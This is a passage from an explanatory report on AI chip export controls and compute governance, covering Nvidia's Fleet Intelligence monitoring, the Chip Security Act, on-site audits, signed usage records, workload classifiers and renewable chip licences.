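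In the March case, as in the Malaysian case that CNAS recounted, the sale looked legitimate and the chips were moved afterwards. Exporters therefore need a way to notice when chips leave the approved site. To address this, Nvidia has developed monitoring software called Fleet Intelligence, and members of Congress have proposed the Chip Security Act.

### What the software collects

Fleet Intelligence is a monitoring service that Nvidia offers free to the owners, operators and cloud tenants of its data-centre chips. Nvidia described it in a May 2026 post, *Introducing NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence*. The operator installs a small program, the agent, on each server. The agent reads the chips' power use, temperature, activity and errors, as well as the condition of the links between them, and sends these readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The operator can then see on a dashboard which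 chips are idle, overheating or likely to fail.

The agent only reads data and cannot change a server's settings. Operators can check what it collects by reading the source code, which Nvidia has published, or by writing a sample of the output to a local file. Jacobs writes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Nvidia cannot use the software to disable a chip, even one found in a forbidden country. The software can supply evidence and raise alerts, but it cannot enforce a limit.

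On Nvidia's newer chips, the service also performs attestation, with Nvidia as the verifier. Once a day or on demand, a separate Nvidia service compares the chip's signed measurements with the values Nvidia recorded when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail.

This check would expose a replica server, because a replica contains no genuine device key. It does not verify the agent, which runs on the server's ordinary processor under the owner's control. To trust the other readings, an auditor needs either some assurance about the agent or measurements that the chip itself signs.

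Attestation works only on Nvidia's two latest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The service can monitor the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but cannot attest it. This gap matters because the H100 is one of the models that C4ADS traced through smuggling routes. The limitation may be in the service rather than the chips, since prototype location checks already run on the H100.

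It is less clear how the service determines location. Press accounts in December 2025 said that it estimates location from reply delays. The May 2026 post describes no timing method. It describes a dashboard that groups machines into "compute zones", which can be sets of machines that the operator enrolled at the same physical or cloud location. An auditor would need to know whether an entry records a measured location or one that the operator typed in at enrolment, because a measured location can reveal that a chip has moved, while a typed one stays the same until the operator changes it.

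### From an option to a condition of supply

Nvidia first presented the software as optional for customers. The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), a Reuters report, said that the company had shown the feature privately but had not yet released it, and that the feature would use its chips' confidential computing functions. Jacobs judged that an optional service was unlikely to control smuggling, since an operator with something to hide could decline to take part. Nvidia made the software generally available in May 2026 and kept it voluntary.

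In November 2026 Nvidia began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol in Fleet Intelligence if they wanted to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by Tom's Hardware and Exame. Partners receive Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to scarce chips, which Nvidia could withhold from companies that did not enrol. Nvidia did not say whether existing partners would have to enrol to keep their status. Enrolment did not automatically give Nvidia location data from every customer.

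On 30 November Nvidia went further and said it would require "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out computing power for AI, to use the software if they are outside the United States. Business Today's *Nvidia creates new security and compliance roles as it tightens checks* reports that the tool will let these customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that administers export controls. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports the same two measures and gives Nvidia's figure for current coverage, more than 100,000 data-centre chips.

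That figure is hard to interpret without a total. Nvidia said in its May post that it runs hundreds of thousands of chips in its own cloud, so the service covers fewer chips than Nvidia operates. Nvidia has not published the share of exported chips that the service covers, which is the number a regulator would need, or how many of the 100,000 are in the countries where smugglers buy chips.

TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that Nvidia has also not given a start date or said how auditors will establish a chip's location. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the company has disclosed no enforcement procedures or penalties. Customers may still comply if they expect Nvidia to stop supplying those who don't, but outsiders cannot yet judge how likely Nvidia is to do so.

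The new requirement applies to specialist cloud companies, so it does not obviously cover resellers or buyers that claim to want chips for their own use. Yet the alleged scheme of 2025 ran through an intermediary that bought servers and passed them on. Chips that never enrol send no readings, so the software alone cannot distinguish a smuggled chip from one whose lawful owner never installed the agent. Nvidia would have to match enrolments against its sales records and ask customers about every chip that has not enrolled.

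### Chips that stay put and serve someone else

A chip can stay at its approved address and still do work that export controls aim to prevent. For example, a Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet, and those chips would pass every location check because they have not moved.

US policy has treated this as a separate problem. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to restrict such rentals, but the bill stalled in the Senate. The Commerce Department then issued rules that took effect on 19 November 2026. Nvidia says it is applying them worldwide and supports legislation to give them a firmer legal basis. It has also warned neocloud customers to limit their Chinese clients to 49%.

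A ceiling like that requires records of who rents the chips, and shell companies can hide renters' identities just as they hide buyers' in hardware sales. Fleet Intelligence records how busy each chip is. It could show that a cluster in Malaysia ran at full load for three months, but not who paid for the work or what the chips computed.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported that the bill would require chip companies to build location verification into their chips before exporting them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026. According to Asianet Newsable's summary of a release from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the main provisions at that stage were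 location verification, a duty on manufacturers to report credible information about possible diversion, and a study of further safeguards.

Representative Bill Huizenga offered a much fuller text, his *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), on 28 June 2026. It covers AI chips for data centres, and the computers that contain them, when a company exports them or moves them between or within foreign countries. It excludes ordinary central processors, network switches and any chip inside the United States. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable checks on whether a product has gone illegally to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo or any other country that Commerce names.

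Despite the name, such a mechanism need not be part of a chip. The amendment accepts four kinds:

| Permitted method | What it can establish | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic on-site audit or inventory | The chips are at the approved site on the day of the visit | Access for inspectors, and a way to tell real chips from replicas |
| Periodic statement by a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another firm that Commerce considers reliable | The company can account for all its chips | Secure and continuous control of the chips, including repair and disposal |
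| Ping-based check through a trusted landmark server | The chip was within a certain distance of the landmark when it replied | A device key that nobody has copied, and a landmark close enough to exclude restricted territory |
| Another method, or a combination, that Commerce accepts | Nobody has diverted the chip, "with significant confidence" | The evidence for that particular method |

In the amendment, "attestations" refers to the company statements in the second row, which are a business's assurances about its inventory, not messages that a chip signs with its device key. A large American cloud company with data centres abroad could probably comply by providing such statements. A small foreign neocloud would more likely need audits or ping-based checks. Commerce could vary the requirements by region and company, according to the risk of diversion.

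Commerce would have only 210 days from enactment to report to Congress on the mechanisms it planned to propose, 270 days to publish draft regulations, and a year to issue the final rule. If the President signed a law with these deadlines on 31 December 2026, the report would be due in late July 2027 and the draft rule in late September, leaving about three months for public comment and revision. Another clause limits the initial requirement to techniques feasible on the day of enactment, so Commerce could not delay the requirement until better chips were available.

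Any requirement for stronger mechanisms would come later. Two years after enactment, and annually for three more years, Commerce would assess possible enhancements, considering factors such as their effect on chip performance, the new vulnerabilities they might introduce and the cost of defeating them at scale. It could then take up to two years to make an enhancement compulsory, so the first such requirement might come about four years after enactment. That matches the longer end of CNAS's estimate of the time needed to harden existing security features.

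The June text is weaker on reporting suspected diversion than the March bill, at least as the Select Committee described that bill. Under the June text, the final rule "may include" a duty to inform BIS, so Commerce could leave it out. If Commerce included it, a company would have to report evidence of tampering. It would also have to report whenever a mechanism still failed, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs, to confirm that a chip was not in a destination of concern.

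Under this wording, an honest company may have to report chips even when it suspects nothing wrong. If 100,000 chips were subject to ping-based checks and 1% remained unconfirmed after repairs, BIS would receive 1,000 reports, most of them probably about faulty connections, chips in storage or sites near a border. The number of reports would depend on where the landmarks are and how long a "reasonable time" is, and the amendment leaves both to Commerce.

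**Kill switches.** A kill switch lets someone disable a chip remotely. Under the amendment, nothing in the section may be "construed to direct" Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing (a restriction on where the chip will work). The same list excludes location checks that need physical changes to the hardware, and mechanisms that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity. This clause is narrower than a ban, though the amendment is often cited for the claim that Congress would forbid kill switches. Nvidia could still build one voluntarily, and another clause preserves Commerce's enforcement powers under other laws. Because the power to require enhanced mechanisms is discretionary, a future administration might also argue that using it is different from being "directed" to do so. A court could well reject that argument,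 but a plain prohibition would have prevented it.

The amendment also gives Commerce powers that don't depend on any function in the chip. Commerce could keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user, and require anyone in the supply chain to provide this information. The record may be as useful as the mechanisms, because a location reading has little value unless the regulator knows where the chip is supposed to be.

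The amendment could also give industry some relief in return. Commerce's reports to Congress may recommend looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms. Commerce may also waive requirements if foreign chips outside the rules become a serious competitive problem. To do so, it must find both an undue burden on US competitiveness and a conflict with national security, show that its existing powers have not solved the problem, and send Congress a quantitative justification 30 days in advance.

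### Status in early December 2026

The Act's most likely route into law is the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version, and negotiators then had to agree on a single text. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two versions' provisions on Asia.

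On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved the inclusion of the Chip Security Act and two related bills in that text, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Eastland cited unnamed people familiar with the negotiations, who said that Scott's was the last approval needed and that the bills had changed little. One of the related bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access by Chinese firms. The other, the Match Act, concerns chipmaking equipment. The final text was not yet public and both chambers still had to pass it, so the Chip Security Act's wording might differ from the June amendment. Eastland wrote that the act would require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad, which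 suggests that it still allows a choice of methods.

Scott gave his approval shortly before his committee publicly questioned Huang about Nvidia's compliance with export controls. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) quotes Huang as saying that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics", and that the company was doing more to prepare for attempts to obtain restricted technology. Members of the House had questioned Huang and Nvidia's general counsel in private earlier that week. Brian Mast, who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, said afterwards that Nvidia's controls had probably been those of a company that makes video game chips.

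### Audits as an alternative

On-site audits avoid most of the technical disputes. They work on chips of any generation, need no new firmware and can cover data centres that are not connected to the internet. But as the smuggling cases show, inspectors may count replicas as real chips, and chips can be moved elsewhere after an inspection.

A signature check can deal with the replicas. Instead of reading labels, an inspector chooses some chips at random and checks their signed replies against a register. The inspector does not have to test every chip. If a fraction *f* of the declared chips is missing and the inspector tests *n* of them at a large site, the probability of finding at least one missing chip is approximately:

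P = 1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>

If 10% of the chips are missing, an inspector who samples 30 has a 96% chance of detecting the loss. If only 1% are missing, the chance falls to 26%, and the inspector would have to test about 300 chips to reach 95%. Random sampling is therefore an efficient way to detect the removal of a large part of a cluster, but it is poor at detecting small losses. The calculation assumes that the inspector, not the operator, chooses the chips.

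Sampling does not shorten the time between inspections. The diversion of $510 million of equipment allegedly took only a few weeks. If inspectors came once a year, a theft at a random date would go unnoticed for six months on average, by which time the chips could be anywhere. A daily electronic check would detect within a day that the chips had stopped responding. The operator might blame repairs or a network failure, but an inspector could visit while the evidence was still recent. Audits and software therefore complement each other, and Nvidia's programme of November 2026 includes both.

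A third source of information is people who know about the smuggling. The Senate has passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their reports and protect them from retaliation. Schemes that involve shell companies, warehouses and fake servers need many participants, and each would have a reason to report the scheme. The bill requires no changes to chips, and unlike Fleet Intelligence, it could help catch buyers who never install any software.

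### Feasibility and the backdoor dispute

The sponsors present the Chip Security Act as a way to enforce existing rules. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee, argues that China's AI development relies heavily on American technology and illicit procurement, and that stricter monitoring would protect American industry and jobs. His committee had concluded that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used restricted Nvidia chips for its model. He also notes that President Trump's AI Action Plan supports location verification. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wants every chip that leaves the country to carry a tag showing where it goes.

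According to Eastland, an industry group that includes Nvidia said that tracking chips was untested and might not be technically feasible. The prototypes and the tests on rented chips make feasibility look hard to dispute for most of the world. Nvidia's own decision to require location reporting from foreign neoclouds also counts against the objection. The claim that tracking is untested is fairer, because no public trial has covered a large commercial fleet or an owner who tries to deceive the verifier. A law that takes effect within a year would leave little time for such trials.

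Nvidia also objects on security grounds. In August 2025, after some commentators and officials suggested that exported chips should have kill switches, the company replied that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It argued that such features would give hackers a way in, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). It has also said that it does not install secret tracking devices.

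This is a strong argument against remote shutdown. A kill switch requires chips to obey an outside command, so anyone who stole the key that authorises it could disable computers in hospitals and laboratories as well as those held by smugglers. A location check requires only a signed reply from the chip. An attacker who took over the landmark could learn roughly where chips are, or falsify the results, but could not use the exchange to stop a computation or read a model's weights. Like any firmware, the firmware that handles the exchange might contain flaws, and independent review is the standard remedy. The Decoder, citing Reuters, reports that software experts think location verification is possible without compromising a chip's security.

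China's cybersecurity agency had already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors by the time the location software became public, and Nvidia strongly denied that there were any. The company could say that customers installed the software themselves, could read its code and were free to refuse it, but foreign neoclouds are no longer free to refuse it. Buyers outside the United States may also object even if the software has no flaws, because an American company would hold records of their equipment for the American government to audit.

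### How far the Clipper comparison goes

Critics of chip governance often invoke the Clipper chip of the 1990s. How well the comparison fits depends on who holds which secrets. Under the Clipper plan, the government would have kept a copy of every chip's key, split between two agencies. With legal authority, investigators could have combined the halves and listened to calls that the participants believed were private. Anyone who stole the keys could have decrypted the same calls, which would have made the keys a target.

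The comparison with Clipper fails on the central complaint against it, government access to private content. A well-designed location check keeps no copies of the chips' secret keys, and the public key that the verifier holds cannot decrypt anything. Clipper's cipher was also classified, so outside experts could not examine it, whereas anyone can read the code for Nvidia's agent.

The confidentiality concern applies somewhat more to Fleet Intelligence than to a location check alone. A landmark server needs only a signature and a reply time. Nvidia's service collects power use, activity and errors from every enrolled server, and a rival or a foreign intelligence agency could use these records to learn when a company was running a large job and how big it was. If governments make location reporting compulsory, they can limit this risk by requiring only the signed reply and leaving other monitoring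 optional. Huizenga's amendment instructs Commerce to prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity when it develops enhanced mechanisms, but it does not specify what data a company may collect.

A function that acts against an AI chip's owner on command, such as a remote shutdown, would most closely resemble the Clipper chip. Like Clipper's stored keys, the authority to shut down chips would give one organisation power over equipment that others bought and rely on. Foreign customers would have to trust that nobody would steal or misuse that authority. Some opponents of location checks fear that the checks are a first step towards remote shutdown. The planned reviews give this fear some basis, because Commerce would have to examine methods of preventing "unauthorized use", a much broader aim than finding smuggled chips.

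## Signed records of chip use and automatic alerts

Fleet Intelligence collects readings through software that the chip's owner controls. A signed usage record would instead use measurements made inside the chip. A secure meter counts the work, the root of trust signs the count with the device key, and a verifier can later check the result without trusting the owner's software. Ansari says such meters are at the research stage.

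Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) introduced the idea of a chip that keeps evidence for inspectors. Chips would occasionally log a fingerprint of the model they were training, and inspectors would use it to check the developer's account of the training. Most later proposals start with something simpler, a trustworthy count of chip use.

### From a meter reading to a linked record

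A secure meter can count several quantities. Arithmetic operations are the closest to what the law measures, and interconnect traffic helps show whether a job was spread over many chips. O'Gara and colleagues cite James Petrie's argument that clock cycles are the best single choice because they are easy to count and hard to falsify. Readings from several meters can be compared to spot problems. If a chip's readings show little arithmetic but full power draw, either something is wrong with a meter or the chip is doing unusual work.

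Every hour, say, the chip would write a record containing:

- its identity and the fingerprint of its firmware
- a record number from a monotonic counter
- the start and end times from a trusted clock
- the meter readings at those times
- a hash of the previous record
- a signature over all of the above

The hash is a fingerprint of the whole previous record, like the firmware fingerprint in attestation. Record 41 contains the hash of record 40, so if anyone altered record 40, its hash would no longer match the one in record 41. The change would also invalidate record 40's signature.

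If an owner deletes record 41, the numbers jump from 40 to 42, and the hash in record 42 matches no record in the file. Because the meter readings are running totals, the verifier can also calculate how much computation is missing by subtracting the last reading in record 40 from the first in record 42. If the owner reorders records, their numbers are out of sequence and their hashes no longer match the preceding records.

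The clock can reveal gaps that the record numbers don't. If record 41 ends at 14:00 and record 42 begins at 09:00 the next day, the numbers are consecutive but 19 hours are unaccounted for. If the meter reading has not changed over that time, the chip was probably off. That conclusion is safe only if the chip cannot compute without its meter running, which the designers would have to guarantee.

Deleting the newest records leaves a shorter chain with no visible break. To rule this out, the verifier sends a fresh challenge, and the chip signs it together with its current record number and latest hash.

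Even if the chip's clock has drifted, a verifier can use a trusted server to establish the earliest and latest times a record could have been made. The server regularly sends the chip a new random number, which the chip includes in its next record, so the record cannot be older than the number. When the server receives the record, it returns a signed receipt with the time, which proves that the record is no newer than the receipt.

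The owner can keep the records in ordinary storage, since changes and deletions would be detectable. Only the key, the counter and the latest hash need the chip's secure memory. At 300 bytes per record, hourly records from 10,000 chips would total about 72 megabytes a day. Shavit considers storing the hashes in his scheme either on the chip or on a server that the verifier trusts. In the server version, the chip waits for an acknowledgement before it resumes work. This protects the evidence from loss, but a server outage could stop a cluster, and the server version wouldn't work at a site without an internet connection.

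### What the records can prove

O'Gara and colleagues distinguish between claims about the amount of computation ("compute accounting"), the type of work ("workload classification"), and the details of that work, such as the data used. These claims require progressively more evidence.

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed from the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of computation | These chips performed 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations last month | A secure meter, with a device key, clock and counter |
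| Type of workload | The cluster only answered users' requests and trained nothing | Trustworthy readings of power, memory use and link traffic over time, for a classifier to analyse |
| Details | The training data left out certain material, or the developer ran an agreed safety test | Hashes of the data, code and weights, and a trusted execution environment or a partial re-run that ties them to the computation |

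The details of a computing job are hard to prove because no single chip processes all of it. In a large training run, only some of the chips handle the input data, so a signed statement from one chip cannot prove which dataset was used. Safety tests pose another problem because the developer might test one model and release another. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests checking that the code and weights in the trusted execution environment are the same during the test as during training or deployment.

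### Adding up to a legal threshold

The EU AI Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations is a natural use for compute accounting. Take 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. That is 40% of the H100's peak as Shavit gives it, and a realistic rate for a large training run. Together they perform 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, so:

10<sup>25</sup> / (4 × 10<sup>18</sup>) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

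They would need about 289 days to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the reporting threshold in the revoked US order. The order also covered computing clusters, but only those capable of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. The cluster in this example would have been well below that threshold, even at its peak speed.

An alert rule would check each signature and chain, subtract each chip's meter reading at the start of the period from its latest one, and add up the differences. The rule would raise an alert when the sum passes 10<sup>25</sup>.

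If 5% of the chips (500) send no records, the sum is 5% too low and reaches 10<sup>25</sup> after 30.5 days, when the true total is already about 1.05 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The verifier can correct for this by assuming that each of these chips worked at its peak rate of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. The corrected sum crosses the threshold after about 27 days, two days too early. This overestimate is cautious and gives the owner a reason to repair the fault.

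An error of two days makes little difference, but the absolute number of silent chips can matter a great deal. If 5% of a fleet of 100,000 chips are silent, those 5,000 chips could perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 58 days at the rate in the example, even if all the others reported accurately.

The sum also differs from the legal threshold, which applies to the training of one model. A fleet's total includes inference (the use of finished models), failed experiments and any scientific work, so it is only an upper limit on the computation used to train any one model on those chips. If a company's chips performed fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> operations in total, no model trained wholly on those chips in that period can have crossed the threshold, and the regulator needs no further information. This would clear many small operators with little effort. However, a fleet of 100,000 chips passes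 the same total in under three days on any kind of work, so the total cannot show whether the fleet trained a model above the threshold.

For large fleets, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes a register in which the operator declares what its chips did. The verifier checks parts of the register, for instance by re-running some of the declared work, and the operator then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. The share of chip time that the operator must explain grows with the fleet. At the rate above, 10<sup>25</sup> operations take about 289,000 chip-days. To rule out a hidden run of that size, an operator with 10,000 chips would have to explain about 92% of its chip time in a year, and one with 100,000 chips more than 99%.

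The EU threshold may change. Ansari reports that the computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, and that some researchers recommend raising the threshold to 10<sup>26</sup>. The Act allows changes but has no formula for them, so alert software should make the threshold an adjustable setting.

### Training transcripts

Shavit's scheme aims at the details of a training run as well as its size.

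1. At random moments, the firmware briefly pauses the chip and copies the part of the model's weights held in its memory to the owner's storage. It logs a hash of the copy.
2. The developer keeps a training transcript, which contains the data in order, the settings, the random seed and full sets of weights saved along the way.
3. Inspectors select chips at random, examine them for tampering and collect the hashes. For each hash, the developer must produce the matching weights and the transcript that led to them.
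4. On a cluster that both sides trust, the verifier re-runs a few short segments of the training, each from one saved set of weights to the next. The result should be nearly the same as the saved weights, though small hardware variations prevent an exact match.
5. Programs on the same cluster check the transcript against the rules, so the inspectors never see the data or the model.

The developer can also log a hash of the data and settings before training starts, which prevents anyone from later writing a false transcript to fit the snapshots. This works less well for reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its training data during training.

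Inspectors need to check only a sample of the chips. The sampling formula for on-site audits applies here too, with *f* replaced by *q*, the probability that a randomly chosen chip holds a snapshot from the forbidden run. For example, an owner with 100,000 H100s would need at least 3.8% of them, running at peak speed, to complete a run of about 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 30 days. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, a participating chip has a 95% chance of holding at least one after a month, so *q* is about 0.036. A 90% chance of detection then takes about 63 inspections a month, or 770 a year. For a run about 13 times larger, Shavit's figure is 60 a year. The guarantee covers only runs that reach at least twice the legal limit, because snapshots from the permitted part of a run are not incriminating.

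Shavit estimated that monitoring ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The number of inspections rises roughly in proportion to the number of chips. Nvidia shipped 3.76 million data-centre chips in 2023 alone, according to a count cited by O'Gara and colleagues, so monitoring would probably take more inspectors now.

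The weakest part of the scheme is step 4. Researchers have fooled earlier checks of this kind, and Shavit leaves a provably secure method as an open problem. In the meantime, verifiers could keep some tests secret, so that a developer would not know which ones a false transcript had to pass. The trusted cluster is also difficult, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order". The firmware also cannot easily distinguish neural network training from climate modelling, so Shavit would exempt some chips from logging until someone solved that problem.

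### Tests of workload classification

Earlier classifiers could recognise AI training with 95% accuracy when the operator cooperated. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested them against an operator trying to hide the training, but two studies have since done so.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) built a classifier to distinguish training from all other work, using nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. Their data came from 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop processor to the B200. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time, missing about 1% of the training and wrongly flagging 3.06% of the other work. Training is recognisable partly because it takes about three times as much computation as inference for the same amount of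 text, since the chip must also work out how to change each weight.

Rahman and Tajdari then disguised training in 20 ways and tested the classifier on each type of disguise after training it on the others. Average accuracy was 95.2%, or 92.2% when they included disguises designed with knowledge of the classifier's inner workings. The hardest disguise reduced detection to 43%. On servers with several chips, where there is more activity to hide, detection was at least 99.6%. That result is more relevant to a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>, which takes thousands of chips to reach in a reasonable time, although the largest server tested had only eight.

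All these figures assume that nobody has tampered with the readings. To prevent tampering, Rahman and Tajdari say the hardware would have to add a protected path from the sensors to the monitoring program, signatures that prevent anyone from substituting or replaying readings, and secure boot for the program itself. More detailed readings would still need this protection, and collecting them can slow the monitored work. One earlier tool that Rahman and Tajdari describe made the work take at least 13 times as long.

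Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the power cable of an H200 instead of using the chip's own readings. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was a noticeable drop in power when the chip updated the weights.

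In 680 further recordings, Gargiulo and Kulp disguised training in four ways. They tested whether a detector developed on three of the disguises could catch the fourth, and repeated this for each disguise. It caught three of them at least 99% of the time, but the other only 48% to 88% of the time. An additional rule raised that figure to at least 98%. They wrote the rule to find the trace this disguise leaves, so the higher figure is weaker evidence about new disguises.

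The disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69%. If the same penalties applied to a large cluster, the 29-day run in the example would take between 40 and 94 days. The disguises also would not hide the work from a secure meter, because the chip still has to perform every operation. Combining compute accounting with classification is therefore stronger than using either alone.

Gargiulo and Kulp tested the current sensor on only one chip, and a regulator would need access to the building and probably a continuous presence there to protect the sensors. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores a remote alternative for cases where the verifier trusts neither the chip nor its host computer. The verifier would try to infer how heavily a chip is in use from its computational effort and memory behaviour. According to the paper, the industry has no standard interface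 for such measurements, which would make it harder to extend a system built for Nvidia chips to those of other makers.

### When to raise an alert

**Threshold alerts** can give advance notice. Ansari describes a proposal for cloud companies to track each customer's chip-hours and send warnings at set fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. In the example, a warning at 80% would come on day 23, six days before the cluster reached 10<sup>25</sup>.

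**Firmware alerts** compare the fingerprint in each record with the list of approved versions. Because every record contains a fingerprint, an owner who ran unapproved firmware for months and restored the approved version just before an inspection would leave either fingerprints of the unapproved version or a gap in the records. A routine update would change the fingerprint on thousands of chips in one night, so the rule should treat each announced update as a single event.

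**Missing reports** are the most common problem and usually the least serious, because chips fail and networks go down. If 50 of the 10,000 chips fail to report on a typical day and each triggers an alert, staff will soon learn to ignore the alerts. A better approach is to count the work that the silent chips could have done. At the H100's peak rate, 10<sup>25</sup> operations take about 116,000 chip-days, which is more than six years for 50 chips but only 23 days for 5,000. A regulator could allow each owner a set number of silent chip-days per year and investigate when the owner exceeds it.

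Classifier alerts need the most care. If a classifier with a false-positive rate of 3.06% examined each of 10,000 chips once a day, and all of them were doing inference, it would raise about 300 false alerts daily. Reviewing each one for half an hour would occupy about 20 people full time. A training run near the threshold uses many chips for weeks, so alerts could be sent only after the classifier had flagged at least 1,000 chips for several days. That would remove most random errors but not systematic ones, because an unusual program that confuses the classifier on one chip will probably confuse it on every chip that runs it. Rahman and Tajdari note that users can also adjust the classifier's sensitivity, so a regulator looking for secret training might accept more false alerts than a cloud company that does not want to accuse its customers.

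The verifier should compute the alerts, because the owner could suppress them. Alerts about firmware and missing reports could go first to the owner's engineers, who can explain most faults, and reach the regulator only if the problem continues past a deadline. Crossing a threshold has legal consequences, so that alert should go straight to the responsible authority, which for the AI Act is the European Commission. When a developer rents its chips, the cloud company holds the records but the developer has the legal duty, so both need to receive the alert.

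### Chips that never report

Signed records cover only the chips that produce them. Shavit therefore proposes a directory that tracks each chip from the factory to its final owner. This is feasible because fewer than two dozen plants could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023. Chips already sold without the necessary security features would remain outside the system, and they would set the minimum size of training run that it could reliably detect.

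A developer might also divide a run among several cloud companies, each of which would see a total below the threshold. The defence is to add up the companies' records, which requires a common identifier for the customer. Rahman and Tajdari cite an argument that regulators can detect divided runs if each company can classify the work on its own chips. Proving which chips worked together as one cluster requires evidence from the links between them.

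### What the reports reveal

Hourly totals contain no data or weights but, like Fleet Intelligence's readings, they reveal when large runs happen and how big they are. O'Gara and colleagues warn that leaks of this information, or even the fear of them, could push developers to race harder. Military users would have stronger reasons to object.

The owner could reduce the exposure by sending the verifier only the hash of each record. The hash commits the owner to the contents without revealing them, and the owner hands over the full record only if the verifier selects it for an audit. Each record would need to include a secret random number, because someone could otherwise guess likely meter readings, hash them and look for a match. However, the verifier cannot add up readings it has not seen. A trusted server could do the addition and release only the total, or only a statement that the total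 is below the threshold.

Workload classification requires more detail, and the most detailed readings are themselves sensitive. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which physical signals from chips revealed the structure and weights of neural networks. Their own sensor took ten million samples a second, but their classifier lost little accuracy when they kept only one sample in 256, so a regulator could probably record much less. The regulator could also analyse the signal inside a sealed device at the site and send out only the result: training, inference or neither.

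## Chips that need a renewable licence to run

Offline licensing limits a chip's computation in advance, whereas signed records reach a regulator after the work is done. The chip runs only while it holds a valid licence, a small signed file that allows a fixed amount of computation. When that allowance runs out, the owner has to supply another licence. The licensing is "offline" because the chip checks the file itself and needs no connection to the issuer while it works. These licences are separate from the export licences that governments grant to sellers.

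Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND described the idea in January 2024, while looking for technical features that might justify exempting some chips from export controls. Three months later, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) set out a minimal version that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update, even to chips it had already sold.

### The life of one licence

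The RAND design has three parts, which O'Gara and colleagues adopt. A licence sets how much work the chip may do, a meter counts that work, and a throttle stops or slows the chip when it has no valid licence. In Petrie's version, the meter counts clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor, and the throttle stops the chip completely.

1. The owner sends the issuer the chip's device identifier, perhaps with details such as its location and purpose. A site without an internet connection for its chips can do this by email.
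2. If the issuer approves, it writes a file containing the identifier, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, and signs it with its private key.
3. The owner loads the file. When the chip next starts, it completes secure boot and then checks the licence.
4. The chip permanently records the licence number as used and adds the allowance to its meter.
5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.
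6. If it finds none, it reports an error and refuses all computation until the owner provides one.

Each field in the file guards against a different abuse:

| Field | What the chip checks | Abuse it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | It matches the issuer's public key and the contents of the file | Forging a licence, or editing a genuine one |
| Device identifier | It is the same as the chip's own | Using one licence on many chips |
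| Licence number | It is higher than any number the chip has already used | Using one licence repeatedly |
| Allowance | It is a plausible amount, and not negative | Running indefinitely on one approval |

Because each licence must have a higher number than the last one loaded, the owner's software must load them in order. If a chip has used licence 57 and the owner then loads licence 60, the chip will no longer accept licences 58 and 59.

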